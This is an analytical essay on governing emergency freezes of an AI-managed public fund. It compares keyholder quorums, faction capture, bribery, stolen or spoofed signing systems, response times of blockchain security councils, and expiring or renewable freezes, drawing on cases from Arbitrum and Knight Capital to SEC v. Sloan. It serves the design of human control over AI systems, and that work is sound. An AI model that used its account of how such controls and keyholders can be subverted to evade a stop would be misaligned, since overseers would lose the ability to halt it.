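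In April 2026 the council froze about 30,766 ether (Ethereum's currency) held by a thief, and announced in *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it. CoinLab reported in *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) that token holders were voting in December on whether to release other frozen assets, from a theft at the exchange Binance. Capturing the council is less rewarding when somebody else decides what happens to frozen assets.

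At Arbitrum this separation depends on the members' restraint. To carry out the April freeze, they briefly gave themselves the ability to move money from another user's account, and several people on the forum asked what would stop them from doing it again. The fund could avoid this problem by issuing keys that can only stop transactions. At ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, four of the eight council members can cancel a malicious proposal, but the council cannot make or change one.

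### Who should hold the keys

L2BEAT judges that preventing capture depends mostly on how a council's members are chosen. It rates councils best when their members are elected, rotate, are publicly known and have technical skill. It is less happy with the network Taiko, whose founding team chose the whole council and included its own employees. At another network, Scroll, the team that had picked the council later dissolved it. L2BEAT would have liked a vote and at least 30 days' notice first. A government could do the same to the fund's keyholders if an ordinary law were enough to abolish them, so a public fund probably needs a stronger safeguard, such as requiring a legislative supermajority.

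Under the faction rule, a keyholder's faction depends on who can reward or punish them after they are appointed, so having different bodies appoint the fund's keyholders may not be enough. For example, a central bank's nominee who hopes to become finance minister may in practice belong to the governing party's faction. The Sanders bill shows how easily keyholders could all end up in one faction, because the president would nominate all seven commissioners.

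Suppose the governing party keeps its three seats, the opposition gets two, and the supreme court and the national auditor appoint one keyholder each. With a quorum of four, the government needs one outside vote for an abusive freeze and the opposition needs two. The opposition's keyholders are not neutral, since they may have their own reasons to freeze the fund, perhaps to embarrass the government, but they are useful because they rarely want the same thing as the government. If the two parties colluded, for instance to protect a company that finances both, they would form a faction of five, and the fund would need at least 11 keyholders to resist them.

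A court should appoint a keyholder rather than have a judge serve as one. Judges are used to resisting political pressure, but few could tell at short notice whether a trading system was malfunctioning, and a judge who had signed a freeze could not fairly rule on it later.

Some keyholders need technical skill, because people who cannot check the evidence have to trust whoever supplies it. When Scroll's team sent its council instructions for checking software changes, members often found errors in the instructions, and L2BEAT once found a wrong permission setting that had to be fixed. But experts who all come from the same few AI companies are likely to share blind spots.

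Staggered terms stop one election from changing the whole board. Arbitrum's voters replace six of the 12 members at a time, so a group that won every seat in one election could block the council but not control it. But staggering mainly delays a takeover. If one of the fund's seven seats came up each year and the government filled them all, it would have a majority after four years. Frequent elections are also tiring. *Security Council Election Process Improvements*, a draft proposal to Arbitrum's voters, says that an election every six months wore out voters and candidates. In August 2026 the voters lengthened terms from one year to two, according to Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council*.

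A faction can also gain power through vacancies. If two independent keyholders resign and the quorum drops to a majority of the remaining five, the governing party's three can act alone. If the quorum stays at four, the two remaining independents need two of the party's votes to freeze the fund. Each independent keyholder therefore needs a deputy, chosen in advance by the body that appointed the keyholder.

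Rules for removing keyholders need similar care. The blockchain project Optimism lets its council remove inactive members while keeping the approval threshold at 75%, according to a guide Michael Lewellen co-wrote for the security firm OpenZeppelin. In a political body, somebody would have to decide who counted as inactive. ENS considered a worse case, in which captured members expel the rest and then block everything. Arbitrum requires nine council votes to remove a member, the same number as for an emergency action, so a group too small to take emergency action cannot first expel its opponents.

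### Stolen, bought and coerced keys

Suppose *s* of the independent keys have been stolen, or their holders bribed or threatened into signing, and *a* of the independent keyholders cannot be reached. The quorum must then be greater than *b* + *s* to prevent an abusive freeze, and at most *n* − *b* − *a* to allow a justified one. The smallest board that satisfies both conditions has 2*b* + *s* + *a* + 1 members. With a faction of three, one stolen key and one unreachable keyholder, the board needs nine members and a quorum of five.

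Separate keys offer little protection if they all depend on one system. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*, citing an analysis by TRM Labs, reports that they apparently got the exchange's own signing system to approve the transfers. Whoever controls such a system doesn't need to steal a key. If the fund's keyholders all approved freezes through one app, an attacker who controlled it could show them a false alarm or send a freeze in their names, then profit by trading against the frozen fund.

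Each keyholder should therefore have a separate device and an independent way to check what it is signing. Lewellen's guide also recommends avoiding too many signers in one country and replacing keys three or four times a year, in case someone has secretly copied one. Precautions like these seem to work. L2BEAT reports that attackers often target people who share control of crypto funds, but have not yet succeeded against a security council.

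Bribery is harder to prevent by technical means. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on blockchain organisations, notes that an attacker needs to bribe only a few people when voting power is concentrated. Representatives who vote on behalf of others may be especially cheap to bribe, because they lose little if the attack succeeds. In the fund, a faction of three needs to bribe only the cheapest of the four independent keyholders.

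Feichtinger and colleagues see naming representatives publicly as a way to deter abuse, since a known representative risks their career and possibly prosecution. But anyone who knows the names also knows whom to threaten, and a briber can check a public vote to see whether the keyholder voted as agreed. The fund should probably still publish the names, since a government would know them anyway. It could keep individual votes secret until a freeze was over, although a bribed keyholder could still find ways to prove how they had voted.

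### Does a high quorum give a minority a veto over safety?

Safety engineers might call the whole approach reckless because it lets a few politicians prevent an AI fund manager from being stopped, whereas anyone may press the emergency stop when a plant is on fire.

The classic argument for high quorums comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), they argue that requiring more people to agree reduces the harm a group can do to those who disagree, but increases the time and effort needed to reach agreement. They write in *The Rule of Unanimity* that unanimity would be the best rule only if reaching a decision took no time or effort. *The Costs of Decision-Making* treats that time and effort as the only rational economic reason to accept less than unanimity. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *On the Optimal Majority Rule*,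 similarly find that unanimity causes harmful delays in large committees searching for an acceptable proposal.

In the fund, those delays cost $2 billion an hour. Unanimity also has a second problem, which Buchanan and Tullock do not address because they are concerned with the harm that collective action does to people who oppose it. When an AI fund manager is failing, the harm comes from inaction, and a high quorum does not protect against that.

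So the objection is right about quorums above n − b. In the illustrative fund, requiring five signatures would let the governing party's three keyholders veto every freeze. Requiring four would remove their formal veto, but they could still block a freeze whenever one of the other four was unavailable. Adding independent keyholders, appointing deputies and giving the government a smaller share of seats all reduce the problem without making abuse easier.

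If none of those is available, the fund has to choose between missing more real failures and allowing more abusive freezes, and missed failures cost far more. Suppose that every freeze ends after a day and that a missed failure also runs for a day. When the faction refuses to act on a real failure, the keyholders miss it 35% of the time with a quorum of three and 76% of the time with a quorum of four, so the higher quorum costs about $19 billion more on average. When the faction attempts an abusive freeze, it always succeeds with a quorum of three but only 18.5% of the time with a quorum of four, so the lower quorum costs about $0.8 billion more on average. The higher quorum therefore saves money only if the faction attempts at least 24 abusive freezes for every real failure it tries to ignore.

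This calculation leaves out what a government could extort by threatening a freeze, and it depends heavily on the one-day limit. If an abusive freeze could last 60 days, preventing each attempt would be worth about $49 billion, and the higher quorum would be the better choice even if such attempts were less common than refusals. A low quorum makes sense only while the freeze is short, which is a reason to require more signatures to continue a freeze than to start one.

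## How quickly multi-party bodies act in an emergency

Automated trading can lose huge sums before anyone works out what is wrong. This happened on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. While processing 212 small customer orders, its software traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

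*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, traces the failure to a botched update. A technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market, and nobody checked. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and engineers had since moved the counter that signalled when an order was complete. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on, so the eighth server kept sending the same orders.

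Knight had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff generally did not read messages of that type. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to anything that could block orders. Engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off the old function there too. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

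Knight spent the 45 minutes noticing the problem and trying to diagnose it, without having to gather signatures from rival parties. A fund with a single keyholder could easily do the same, and at $2 billion an hour, the illustrative fund would lose $1.5 billion in that time. Its keyholders should therefore freeze first and diagnose afterwards, as the 2% threshold already implies. Adding keyholders lengthens only the time between noticing a failure and ordering the freeze, and we can't estimate that delay from Knight's case.

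### Why blockchains offer the best record

The best evidence on that delay comes from blockchain protocols, programs that hold, lend or exchange their users' money. Many let a group of keyholders pause the program under an m-of-n rule. Thieves attack these protocols often, and the public blockchain records the times of the theft and the pause.

A public fund's keyholders would probably act more slowly than the people who pause protocols. A theft is usually easy to recognise, but keyholders could argue for hours about whether an AI fund manager is failing or has just made an unpopular investment. The people who pause protocols also tend to be engineers and companies that want the protocol to survive, not the appointees of rival parties. Each minute saved would probably matter more to the fund, though, because a failing AI fund manager may go on losing money for hours, whereas a thief can empty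 a protocol in one transaction, before anyone could react.

### How long emergency pauses take

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They set aside 104 in which emergency powers could not have helped, such as the collapse of the exchange FTX. In the other 601, with $9.6 billion at stake, somebody used an emergency power 130 times. Elem and Talmon could verify the timing, who acted and how much it helped for 52 of those interventions.

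| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain the incident | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small set of signers | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| General vote | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

A set of signers is a fixed group of keyholders, often the protocol's own team and sometimes just one person. A delegated council has a limited mandate and usually has to report on its actions, so it is the closest match to the fund's seven keyholders. In a general vote, everyone who holds the protocol's tokens or helps run the network can vote.

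These times start at the first credible alert, so they exclude any time when the damage went unnoticed. Thieves took $625 million from the Ronin network in 2022, and nobody detected the theft for six days.

The times also cover only the groups that acted. In 471 of the 601 incidents, nobody used an emergency power. Some protocols didn't have one, and Balancer, an exchange protocol, could no longer pause some of its pools because it had let that power expire. In other cases the keyholders may have failed to agree, but we can't tell from the sample how often. Elem and Talmon point out in the slides for a talk that doing nothing can be the safe choice for a keyholder's career, because it leaves no record. People do intervene in most of the biggest thefts, though often too late. *Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post that accompanies the paper, reports that people tried to intervene for about 81%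 of the money at risk but recovered only 26.5%.

Narrow interventions were at least as fast as broad ones, with a median of 90 minutes when keyholders blocked particular accounts or functions and 114 minutes when they stopped a whole protocol or network. But a narrow freeze can miss some of the ways to move money. In November 2025 the Sonic network froze a thief's accounts within two hours, but 78.5% of the money still got away because the thief had approved transfers from a different account. A freeze that stopped the AI fund manager's trades on exchanges but not its private derivatives contracts could fail in the same way.

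### Why the slowest bodies have the highest success rates

The higher success rates of slow deliberation mostly reflect the kind of work each body does. The success rate appears to be the average share of the money that an intervention saved or recovered. General votes tend to come after somebody else has stopped the loss. When a thief robbed Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network, in May 2025, the network's operators blocked $162 million by refusing to process the thief's transactions. A vote then authorised the money's recovery, with 90.9% of the voting power in favour. Elem and Talmon themselves say that success in these cases has more to do with recovery and legitimacy than with containing a theft.

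Signers, by contrast, usually have to act during a theft, and some thefts are over within a single transaction. Their 38% may be close to the best anyone could have done in those cases.

The samples are also tiny. The 87.8% for general votes is the average of five cases. The Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Mechanisms of Intervention* gave an earlier figure of 73.2%. Elem and Talmon's revised paper moved two doubtful cases out of the category, which probably explains most of the change.

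Losses are very uneven too, with fewer than 50 incidents accounting for about 80% of the money. Elem and Talmon fit a power law with an exponent of 1.33, which means that a theft ten times as large is about 21 times as rare. Under such a law the average loss is finite but the variance is infinite, so one new theft could overturn an average based on 52 cases. (The fit is rough. Their own statistical test gives p < 0.001, which would normally count against a power law.)

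The ranking by speed is more believable because the gaps are large and have an obvious cause. One theft in 2026 also allows a direct comparison.

### One theft and three freezes

At 17:35 UTC on 18 April 2026, a thief took tokens worth about $292 million from the Kelp DAO protocol in one transaction. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that a small group of Kelp's keyholders paused the protocol 46 minutes later, at 18:21. The pause blocked the thief's attempts at 18:26 and 18:28 to take another $100 million.

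Aave, a lending protocol, accepted the stolen tokens as collateral. Its emergency council began to freeze lending against them at 18:52, 77 minutes after the theft, according to *rsETH incident* (2026), a post on Aave's forum. Meanwhile, the thief borrowed about $200 million in other currency against them.

Arbitrum's nine-of-twelve council froze the same thief's ether much later. BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) dates the freeze to 03:35 UTC on 21 April, 58 hours after the theft. The freeze was still worthwhile because the money had not moved. Less than five hours later, the thief began moving funds held elsewhere into dozens of new accounts.

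### Why Arbitrum's council takes a day

That delay was somewhat longer than usual for Arbitrum. In July 2026 L2BEAT reported that the council's actions take at least 24 hours on average. Elem and Talmon's delegated councils took 60 to 90 minutes.

Much of the gap probably comes from the councils' different tasks. Aave's council uses an existing switch, and a mistaken pause is usually reversible. Arbitrum's council acts by changing the network's core software, where a mistake could lose everyone's money. In April, outside contributors first had to write the change. The council then verified it before signing, as *Security Council Emergency Action* describes. Most members have their own tools for checking such changes, and L2BEAT says this makes it very hard to trick them into signing something malicious.

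The two figures also measure different things. Elem and Talmon's is a median for nine well-documented emergencies. L2BEAT's is an average, which a few slow cases can raise, and it may include less urgent work. L2BEAT bases its figure on its own observations of the council and has not published the individual times.

Arbitrum's high quorum explains less of the gap than one might expect. Suppose that each keyholder takes a time T to sign on average, that they respond independently, and that their times follow an exponential distribution (most are short, a few very long). The average wait for the m-th signature out of n is then

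T × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − m + 1)).

If members respond independently, with exponentially distributed response times averaging T, the expected wait is 1.27T for nine of 12 signatures and 0.76T for four of seven. The higher quorum therefore takes about 1.7 times as long. Arbitrum's nine-of-12 council would need 24 hours if its average member took about 19, so making each decision easier to check would save far more time than removing a few signers.

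In the illustrative fund, if each keyholder takes an hour on average to sign, the average wait for the four signatures a freeze needs is about 46 minutes. If the governing party's three keyholders refuse, all four of the others must sign, and the average wait rises to 125 minutes. The freeze would still go ahead, but the delay would cost the fund another $2.6 billion.

L2BEAT warns that an attacker could stage an emergency to rush a council into approving something harmful, and it recommends giving the power to pause to somebody else. The danger is smaller for a fund whose keys can only stop transactions, because the worst result of a hasty signature is a false freeze.

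### Balancer's lower threshold

Balancer tried to speed up its emergency group by reducing the signatures required from four of seven to three of seven. The proposal, *[BIP-883] Emergency Safe Governance Improvements Q4 2025* (2025), argues that waiting for a fourth signer could delay an urgent response, and that the group might be unable to act at all if several members were away. Karpatkey, which votes on behalf of token holders, recorded its vote in favour in the last week of October 2025. This was before the large theft from Balancer on 3 November, so the change was not a reaction to the theft.

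If the signers respond as in the formula above, the change shortens the average wait by a third, from 0.76T to 0.51T. The signers' readiness may matter more. Balancer later replaced a signer to improve coverage across time zones, according to the group's official documentation, *Emergency subDAO*. A different group of Balancer keyholders, which carries out routine decisions, often took more than three weeks to approve transactions that voters had already passed, according to *[BIP-907] Update DAO Multisig Signer Set and Adjust Annual Stipend*.

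The proposal wrongly calls three of seven a majority. Balancer is protected because no organisation has enough keys to act alone. The same change would remove that protection in the illustrative fund, because the governing party's three keyholders could then act alone.

But the fund could copy Balancer's safeguard along with its threshold, and require three signatures, at least one of them from outside the governing party's group. With the same signing chances as before (70% in a real failure, 5% without cause), an abusive freeze by the party would succeed 18.5% of the time, the same as with a quorum of four. If the party refused to act on a real failure, the other keyholders would fail to freeze the fund 35% of the time, compared with 76% under a quorum of four. This rule protects better against the governing party than a plain quorum of four, but it lets other groups freeze the fund with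 fewer allies. If the opposition had appointed two of the keyholders, those two would need only one more signature instead of two.

### What a slow council costs

Elem and Talmon offer a formula for comparing emergency designs. For a design d, it is

ExpectedCost(d) = CentralizationCost(d) + Σ Pr[h] × (Time(d) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(d)).

The sum runs over every kind of failure h. Pr[h] is the chance of that failure in a year, and DamageRate(h) is the damage it does per hour. Time(d) is how many hours design d takes to stop it. BlastRate(d) is the harm the freeze does to people who had nothing to do with the failure. CentralizationCost(d) is the harm from having the power at all, even if nobody ever uses it, because people trust a system less if someone can override it.

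Suppose that the illustrative fund has a 5% chance each year of a failure that loses $2 billion an hour. The delay alone then costs 0.05 × Time × $2 billion a year:

| Who can freeze the fund | Time to stop a failure | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 30 minutes | $0.05 billion |
| A council with a ready-made switch | 90 minutes | $0.15 billion |
| A council as slow as Arbitrum's | 24 hours | $2.4 billion |
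| A general vote | 1 week | $16.8 billion |

If the freeze does the same harm in every case, a single key saves $2.35 billion a year compared with the 24-hour council. The single key is therefore worth having only if the extra abuse it permits costs less than that each year.

Almost all of this saving comes from avoiding the day-long wait, which doesn't require a single key. A council that acted within 90 minutes would cost only $0.1 billion a year more than the single key, and one extra day-long abusive freeze every ten years would cancel that difference. Going below half an hour adds little. Liqwid, another lending protocol, gave its core team a one-signature switch meant to work within 5 to 15 minutes, but cutting the fund's delay from 30 minutes to 15 would save only $25 million a year.

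The $2.35 billion figure overstates the single key's advantage, even over a slow council, because it assumes the keyholder is always available and never wrong. If the keyholder instead responds in time to 70% of failures and the council stops the rest after a day, the expected loss rises from $0.05 billion to about $0.76 billion. If there are also 20 false alarms a year and the keyholder wrongly acts on 5% of them, the fund suffers one needless day-long freeze each year, at a cost of $1 billion. The single key is then better than the slow council only if abuse costs less than about $0.65 billion a year.

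The cost of distrust is harder to estimate. Elem and Talmon calculate it from a protocol's market value, a discount rate and the mood of online discussion, which they measured using software that scored the positive and negative words in 271 posts. They admit that this term and BlastRate are better as aids to thinking than as reliable measurements. For a public fund, the term would have to include whatever a government could extract by threatening a freeze. On a $7 trillion fund, $2.35 billion is about 0.03%, so even slight damage of this kind would outweigh the time saved.

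However, adding a one-in-200-year failure that loses $20 billion an hour would double every figure in the table, and so double the value of acting quickly.

The formula counts the harm from a freeze only once, however long the freeze lasts, which does not suit a fund. Elem and Talmon argue that a three-hour pause is not three times as bad as a one-hour pause. That may be true of short pauses, but according to BlockSec, Aave's response to the Kelp theft locked up the money of customers who had never touched the stolen tokens. Five of the six affected markets were still frozen four days after the theft. For the fund, each extra day costs another $1 billion, so the formula has to multiply the harm by the length of the freeze.

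Whether a single key is affordable depends largely on how long the freeze lasts. If a government used one to freeze the fund for two weeks before an election every four years, the cost would average $3.5 billion a year, more than the key could save. If the freeze ended after one day and the government could not repeat it, the cost would fall to $0.25 billion a year.

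## Freezes that expire unless renewed

The simplest way to keep a freeze short is to have it end automatically at a fixed time, as emergency pauses do on the blockchain project Optimism. Keyholders who want it to last longer must vote to renew it.

The power to freeze and a keyholder's term of office can also expire. The AI fund manager starts trading again when a freeze expires, but if the power to freeze expires, nobody can stop the AI fund manager at all. If a keyholder's term ends and nobody has named a successor, the deputy should take over. If the keyholder stayed on instead, a government that liked them could keep them in office by delaying the appointment.

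### Who has to win the vote

Suppose the governing party's three keyholders persuade one independent member to sign an abusive freeze. If the freeze has no end date, lifting it takes four signatures, so all four independent members must agree, including the one who signed. If each has a 70% chance of agreeing on any given day, all four agree on 24% of days, and the freeze lasts about four days on average.

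If the freeze instead expires daily unless four keyholders renew it, the party has to find a fourth signature every day. If each independent member has a 5% chance of signing without cause, a renewal passes 18.5% of the time and the average freeze lasts 1.2 days. Expiry saves the fund almost $3 billion per abusive freeze without changing anyone's mind, because the freeze now ends, rather than continues, when too few keyholders take part.

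Expiry gives less protection against wrongful freezes if the same keyholders would sign again. A keyholder who has taken a bribe or believes a false alarm will probably do so the next day. Expiry therefore does little against a faction with a dependable majority.

The renewal requirement also makes it harder for keyholders to deal with a real failure. They know when the renewal vote will take place, so suppose each keyholder who cooperates has a 95% chance of turning up and signing. If all seven cooperate, a renewal almost never fails. If the governing party's three refuse, the other four must all sign, and 18.5% of renewals fail. A five-day repair needs four renewals, so in that case there is a 56% chance that at least one fails. The broken AI fund manager would then go back to losing $2 billion an hour.

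Some security designs avoid deadlines because an attacker could exploit them. *PerMIT* (2026), a scheme for protecting the memory that AI agents share, lets participants freeze a stored item by disputing it. The dispute has no deadline, so the item can stay frozen indefinitely. That is tolerable for one item among many, but a fund that loses $1 billion a day while frozen needs some other protection against a premature restart.

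### How long a freeze should last

Expiry makes it possible to put a ceiling on the damage from abuse:

Maximum harm per year = daily cost × longest possible freeze × number of freezes allowed per year.

If a freeze in the illustrative fund can last one day and the keyholders can order four a year, abuse costs at most $4 billion a year. If renewals can extend each freeze to 14 days, the maximum is $56 billion. Without a limit on the number of freezes, a faction could keep the fund frozen for almost the whole year by ordering a new freeze a minute after each one lapses.

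Under a simple annual limit, a faction could use up all the freezes in January and leave the fund unprotected for the rest of the year. *PerMIT* limits how often each participant can dispute the same item and keeps a separate tally of disputes that turn out to be wrong. The fund could similarly count freezes against the keyholders who signed them, but it should count only those with inadequate grounds, because nearly all honest freezes will prove unnecessary too.

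But a freeze must also last long enough for someone to diagnose and repair the fault, which can take a while. The US government lifted its June order against Fable 5 after 18 days, and Anthropic had spent part of that time training a new filter. A freeze is worth extending until the chance that the fault remains falls to 1 in 48, the same threshold as for starting one.

Suppose that repairs take two days on average and that their length follows an exponential distribution. The chance that a repair is still unfinished then falls to the 1-in-48 threshold after 2 × ln 48, or 7.7, days. But if every freeze lasted 7.7 days, each abusive one would cost $7.7 billion. A one-day freeze with renewals is cheaper if keyholders renew it when they have found a fault and let it lapse otherwise.

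### Renewing a freeze on the same facts

A time limit means little if officials can renew a freeze indefinitely without learning anything new. The SEC once did this to a company called Canadian Javelin. The law let the SEC suspend trading in a share without a hearing "for a period not exceeding ten days", but it suspended Canadian Javelin's shares ten days at a time from November 1973 to January 1975, over allegedly misleading press releases. Three months later it suspended them again because Canadian police were investigating suspected manipulation of the share price, and issued another 37 orders in a row.

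Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares and argued his own case, challenged the practice and won. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a suspension could last at most ten days for any single set of circumstances, even if the SEC reconsidered the need for it every ten days. The SEC said it had three separate reasons for the second series of orders. The Court doubted that they were separate and pointed out that three reasons would still leave 34 orders unexplained.

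The SEC also argued that it needed longer suspensions because its other remedies were too slow. Justice Rehnquist, who wrote the Court's opinion, replied that the ten days were for preparing those remedies, such as a court injunction or the suspension of a company's registration. Those remedies took longer because most required notice and a hearing. He added that if the SEC mainly wanted to warn investors, it could publish what it knew after ten days and let them decide. The SEC had issued consecutive orders since 1944, but the Court did not accept long practice as a substitute for permission from Congress.

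Congress has since adjusted the limits. Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act now lets the SEC suspend trading in a single security for up to ten business days. In a market-wide emergency, the SEC can issue orders lasting up to ten business days and extend them to a total of 30 calendar days. It can also halt all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days if the president does not object. In September 2008, the SEC banned short selling (betting on a fall in price) in the shares of financial companies, subject to the 30-day limit. It extended the ban once and ended it after about three weeks.

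An outright ban on renewing a freeze on the same facts would suit the fund less well, because a fault may take five days to repair and the facts that justified the freeze would not change in that time. The ban makes more sense when the keyholders have not found a fault. Suppose they start with a 10% chance that the AI fund manager is failing, and that a day of checking would uncover a real fault 70% of the time. After one day without a finding, the chance falls to 3.2%. After two days, it falls to 1.0%, which is below the threshold for a freeze. Even if they start at 50%, four days without a finding bring it down to 0.8%.

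The same facts become weaker evidence as the checks continue without finding a fault. A fund could allow a few renewals during the search, then require the keyholders to identify a specific fault. To stop the AI fund manager without identifying one, they would have to use a slower procedure with a hearing, such as dismissal. A faction could respond by inventing a new suspicion every few days. The Court's treatment of the SEC's three reasons suggests asking whether each new reason would have justified a freeze by itself.

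The case also shows how short orders can escape review. Sloan filed his second challenge nine days before the last suspension ended, and the Supreme Court ruled two years after it ended. The SEC argued that there might be nothing left to decide. The Court decided the case anyway because the orders were too short for a court to review in time and the SEC could reasonably be expected to repeat them. A one-day freeze would end even sooner, so whoever reviews the fund's freezes needs the power to rule on one that has already expired.

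### Why renewal becomes routine

Israel declared a state of emergency in May 1948 and has never let it lapse. Since the 1990s its parliament, the Knesset, has had to renew the emergency at least once a year. It keeps doing so partly because many ordinary laws and regulations came to depend on the emergency for their legal force, so it would have to replace them before ending the emergency. A civil rights group challenged the emergency in court in 1999, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2012.

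In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over the hostages in Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Dozens of others are in force. The act also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for four decades Congress hardly ever did so. A vote to end an emergency needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

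Under the American rule, the person who declared an emergency can renew it with a short notice, so in practice it can continue indefinitely. An expiry date puts the burden on those who want an extension only if renewal depends on somebody who might refuse. In Britain, for example, government orders to the Bank of England on monetary policy lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them.

Long-running emergencies are not necessarily abusive. Many American ones support sanctions that Congress favours, and the reasons for some have lasted decades. Emergencies that ended on time also attract less attention, so famous examples make automatic renewal seem more common than it is. Still, the Israeli case shows a danger for the fund. If other arrangements, such as a budget that counted on the fund's idle cash, came to depend on a freeze, keyholders would have a reason to renew it that had nothing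 to do with the AI fund manager.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to detect rubber-stamping automatically. It describes a system of rules for an economy of AI agents, overseen by a panel of human adjudicators. Software flags any adjudicator who approves more than 95% of requests, or more than 20 in a row, and freezes the system after two such alerts about the same person. This test can flag honest adjudicators, because someone who sees mostly sound requests should approve most of them. Ruan and Zhang estimate that an honest adjudicator who approves 85% of requests triggers an alert in about 4% of 30-day periods, and one who approves 95% triggers an alert in 24%. The fund's keyholders would vote on far fewer renewals, so their voting records would be even weaker evidence of rubber-stamping.

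### Requiring a larger majority each time

The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a more direct remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A government could declare an emergency alone, but only for the week or so that the legislature needed to meet. A simple majority could then continue it for two months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the following two months 70%, and every further extension 80%. A fairly small minority could therefore end a long emergency by voting against an extension, and a government would know from the start that it could not rely on its own party's votes for long.

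The idea works badly in the illustrative fund. Suppose again that each keyholder outside the governing party has a 5% chance of signing an unjustified renewal and a 95% chance of signing a justified one. The party's three keyholders vote for every abusive renewal and against every justified one. The last two columns show the results with four independent members added to the board.

| Votes needed to renew | Abusive renewal passes (7 keyholders) | Justified renewal fails (7 keyholders) | Abusive renewal passes (11 keyholders) | Justified renewal fails (11 keyholders) |
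|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% | 18.5% | 34% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 100% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 7 | under 0.001% | 100% | 0.04% | 5.7% |
| 8 | not possible | not possible | under 0.01% | 34% |

With seven keyholders, the governing party can block any renewal that needs five votes, so it can restart a failing AI fund manager by waiting a day for the freeze to expire. With 11 keyholders, the requirement can rise from five votes to six, and perhaps to seven, before the risk to justified renewals becomes serious. Ackerman's 80% would still be too high, because the party could block a renewal that needs nine of 11 votes. The board would need 15 members to prevent a faction of three from blocking an 80% vote by itself.

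Ackerman was writing about states of emergency. When one lapses, ordinary law returns and the police can still investigate terrorists. Letting a freeze lapse carries a different risk, because the failure it stopped may resume. His proposal would fit the fund better if something safer than the same AI fund manager took over when the freeze expired.

Strict renewal rules can also push officials towards other powers. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of these rules, under which parliament can first extend a state of emergency by a majority but needs 60% for later extensions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote in parliament. The government kept it in place for two years.

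### How the EU removed an expiry date

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union froze about €210 billion in assets that Russia's central bank held in Europe. Kreilinger (2025) explains in *Article 122 TFEU* that the freeze lapsed every six months unless all 27 member states agreed to renew it. Every renewal passed, but any one government could have returned the money to Russia by refusing to renew the freeze. The EU worried most about Hungary and Slovakia.

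On 12 December 2025 the EU moved the freeze to a different legal basis, Article 122 of its treaty. This article allows a qualified majority (normally 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the population) to adopt economic measures in a crisis. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any transfer of the assets and has no expiry date. The ban is to end when Russia has stopped the war and paid reparations, and its actions no longer seriously threaten Europe's economy. The European Commission must review the situation every year, starting by 31 December 2026, but the ban does not lapse automatically. To end it, the Commission has to propose an amendment and a qualified majority has to pass it.

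The EU therefore lowered the number of votes needed to continue the freeze, which removed the veto, and at the same time made continuation the default, which put the burden on anyone who wants the freeze to end. It could have made the first change without the second, because a freeze that lapsed every year unless a qualified majority renewed it would also have stopped Hungary from ending it alone.

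The EU wanted more certainty than that in part because it hoped to lend Ukraine up to €165 billion on the basis of the frozen cash. Most of the assets were at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. According to NV's *EU freezes Russian central bank assets indefinitely* (2025), which cites Reuters, officials wanted the indefinite freeze partly to persuade Belgium to support the loan. Other plans had come to depend on the freeze, as they had on Israel's emergency laws.

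The legal position is still uncertain. The Council justified the ban as proportionate because it is "limited in time and reversible", which is difficult to reconcile with the lack of an end date. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the measure is foreign policy, and that the EU exceeded its powers by adopting it under an economic article. Belgium voted for the regulation, but it reportedly joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in stating for the record that the vote should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity.

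The Insider reported that Russia's central bank sued in February 2026, arguing among other things that the regulation denied it access to justice. In October the EU's court let 12 member states and the Commission join the case (РАПСИ, *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России*, 2026). Hungary's separate challenge to aid for Ukraine that comes from the frozen assets failed in September (Euronews, *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid*, 2026).

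The case is a warning against making freezes of the fund too hard to renew. If renewal required all seven keyholders to agree, any one of them could restart a failing AI fund manager by refusing, or demand something in return for agreeing. Somebody would eventually look for a way around the rule, and might remove the expiry date along with the veto. A renewal rule is more likely to stay in place during a real failure if the keyholders can meet it.

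### When the power to freeze expires

At Balancer, the exchange protocol that lowered its emergency quorum, the power to freeze itself expired. Customers trade against pools of tokens that Balancer's software manages, and its designers gave some pools a pause switch that worked only for a limited time after launch. This meant customers would not have to trust the keyholders for ever, but it relied on any serious flaw showing up while the switch still worked.

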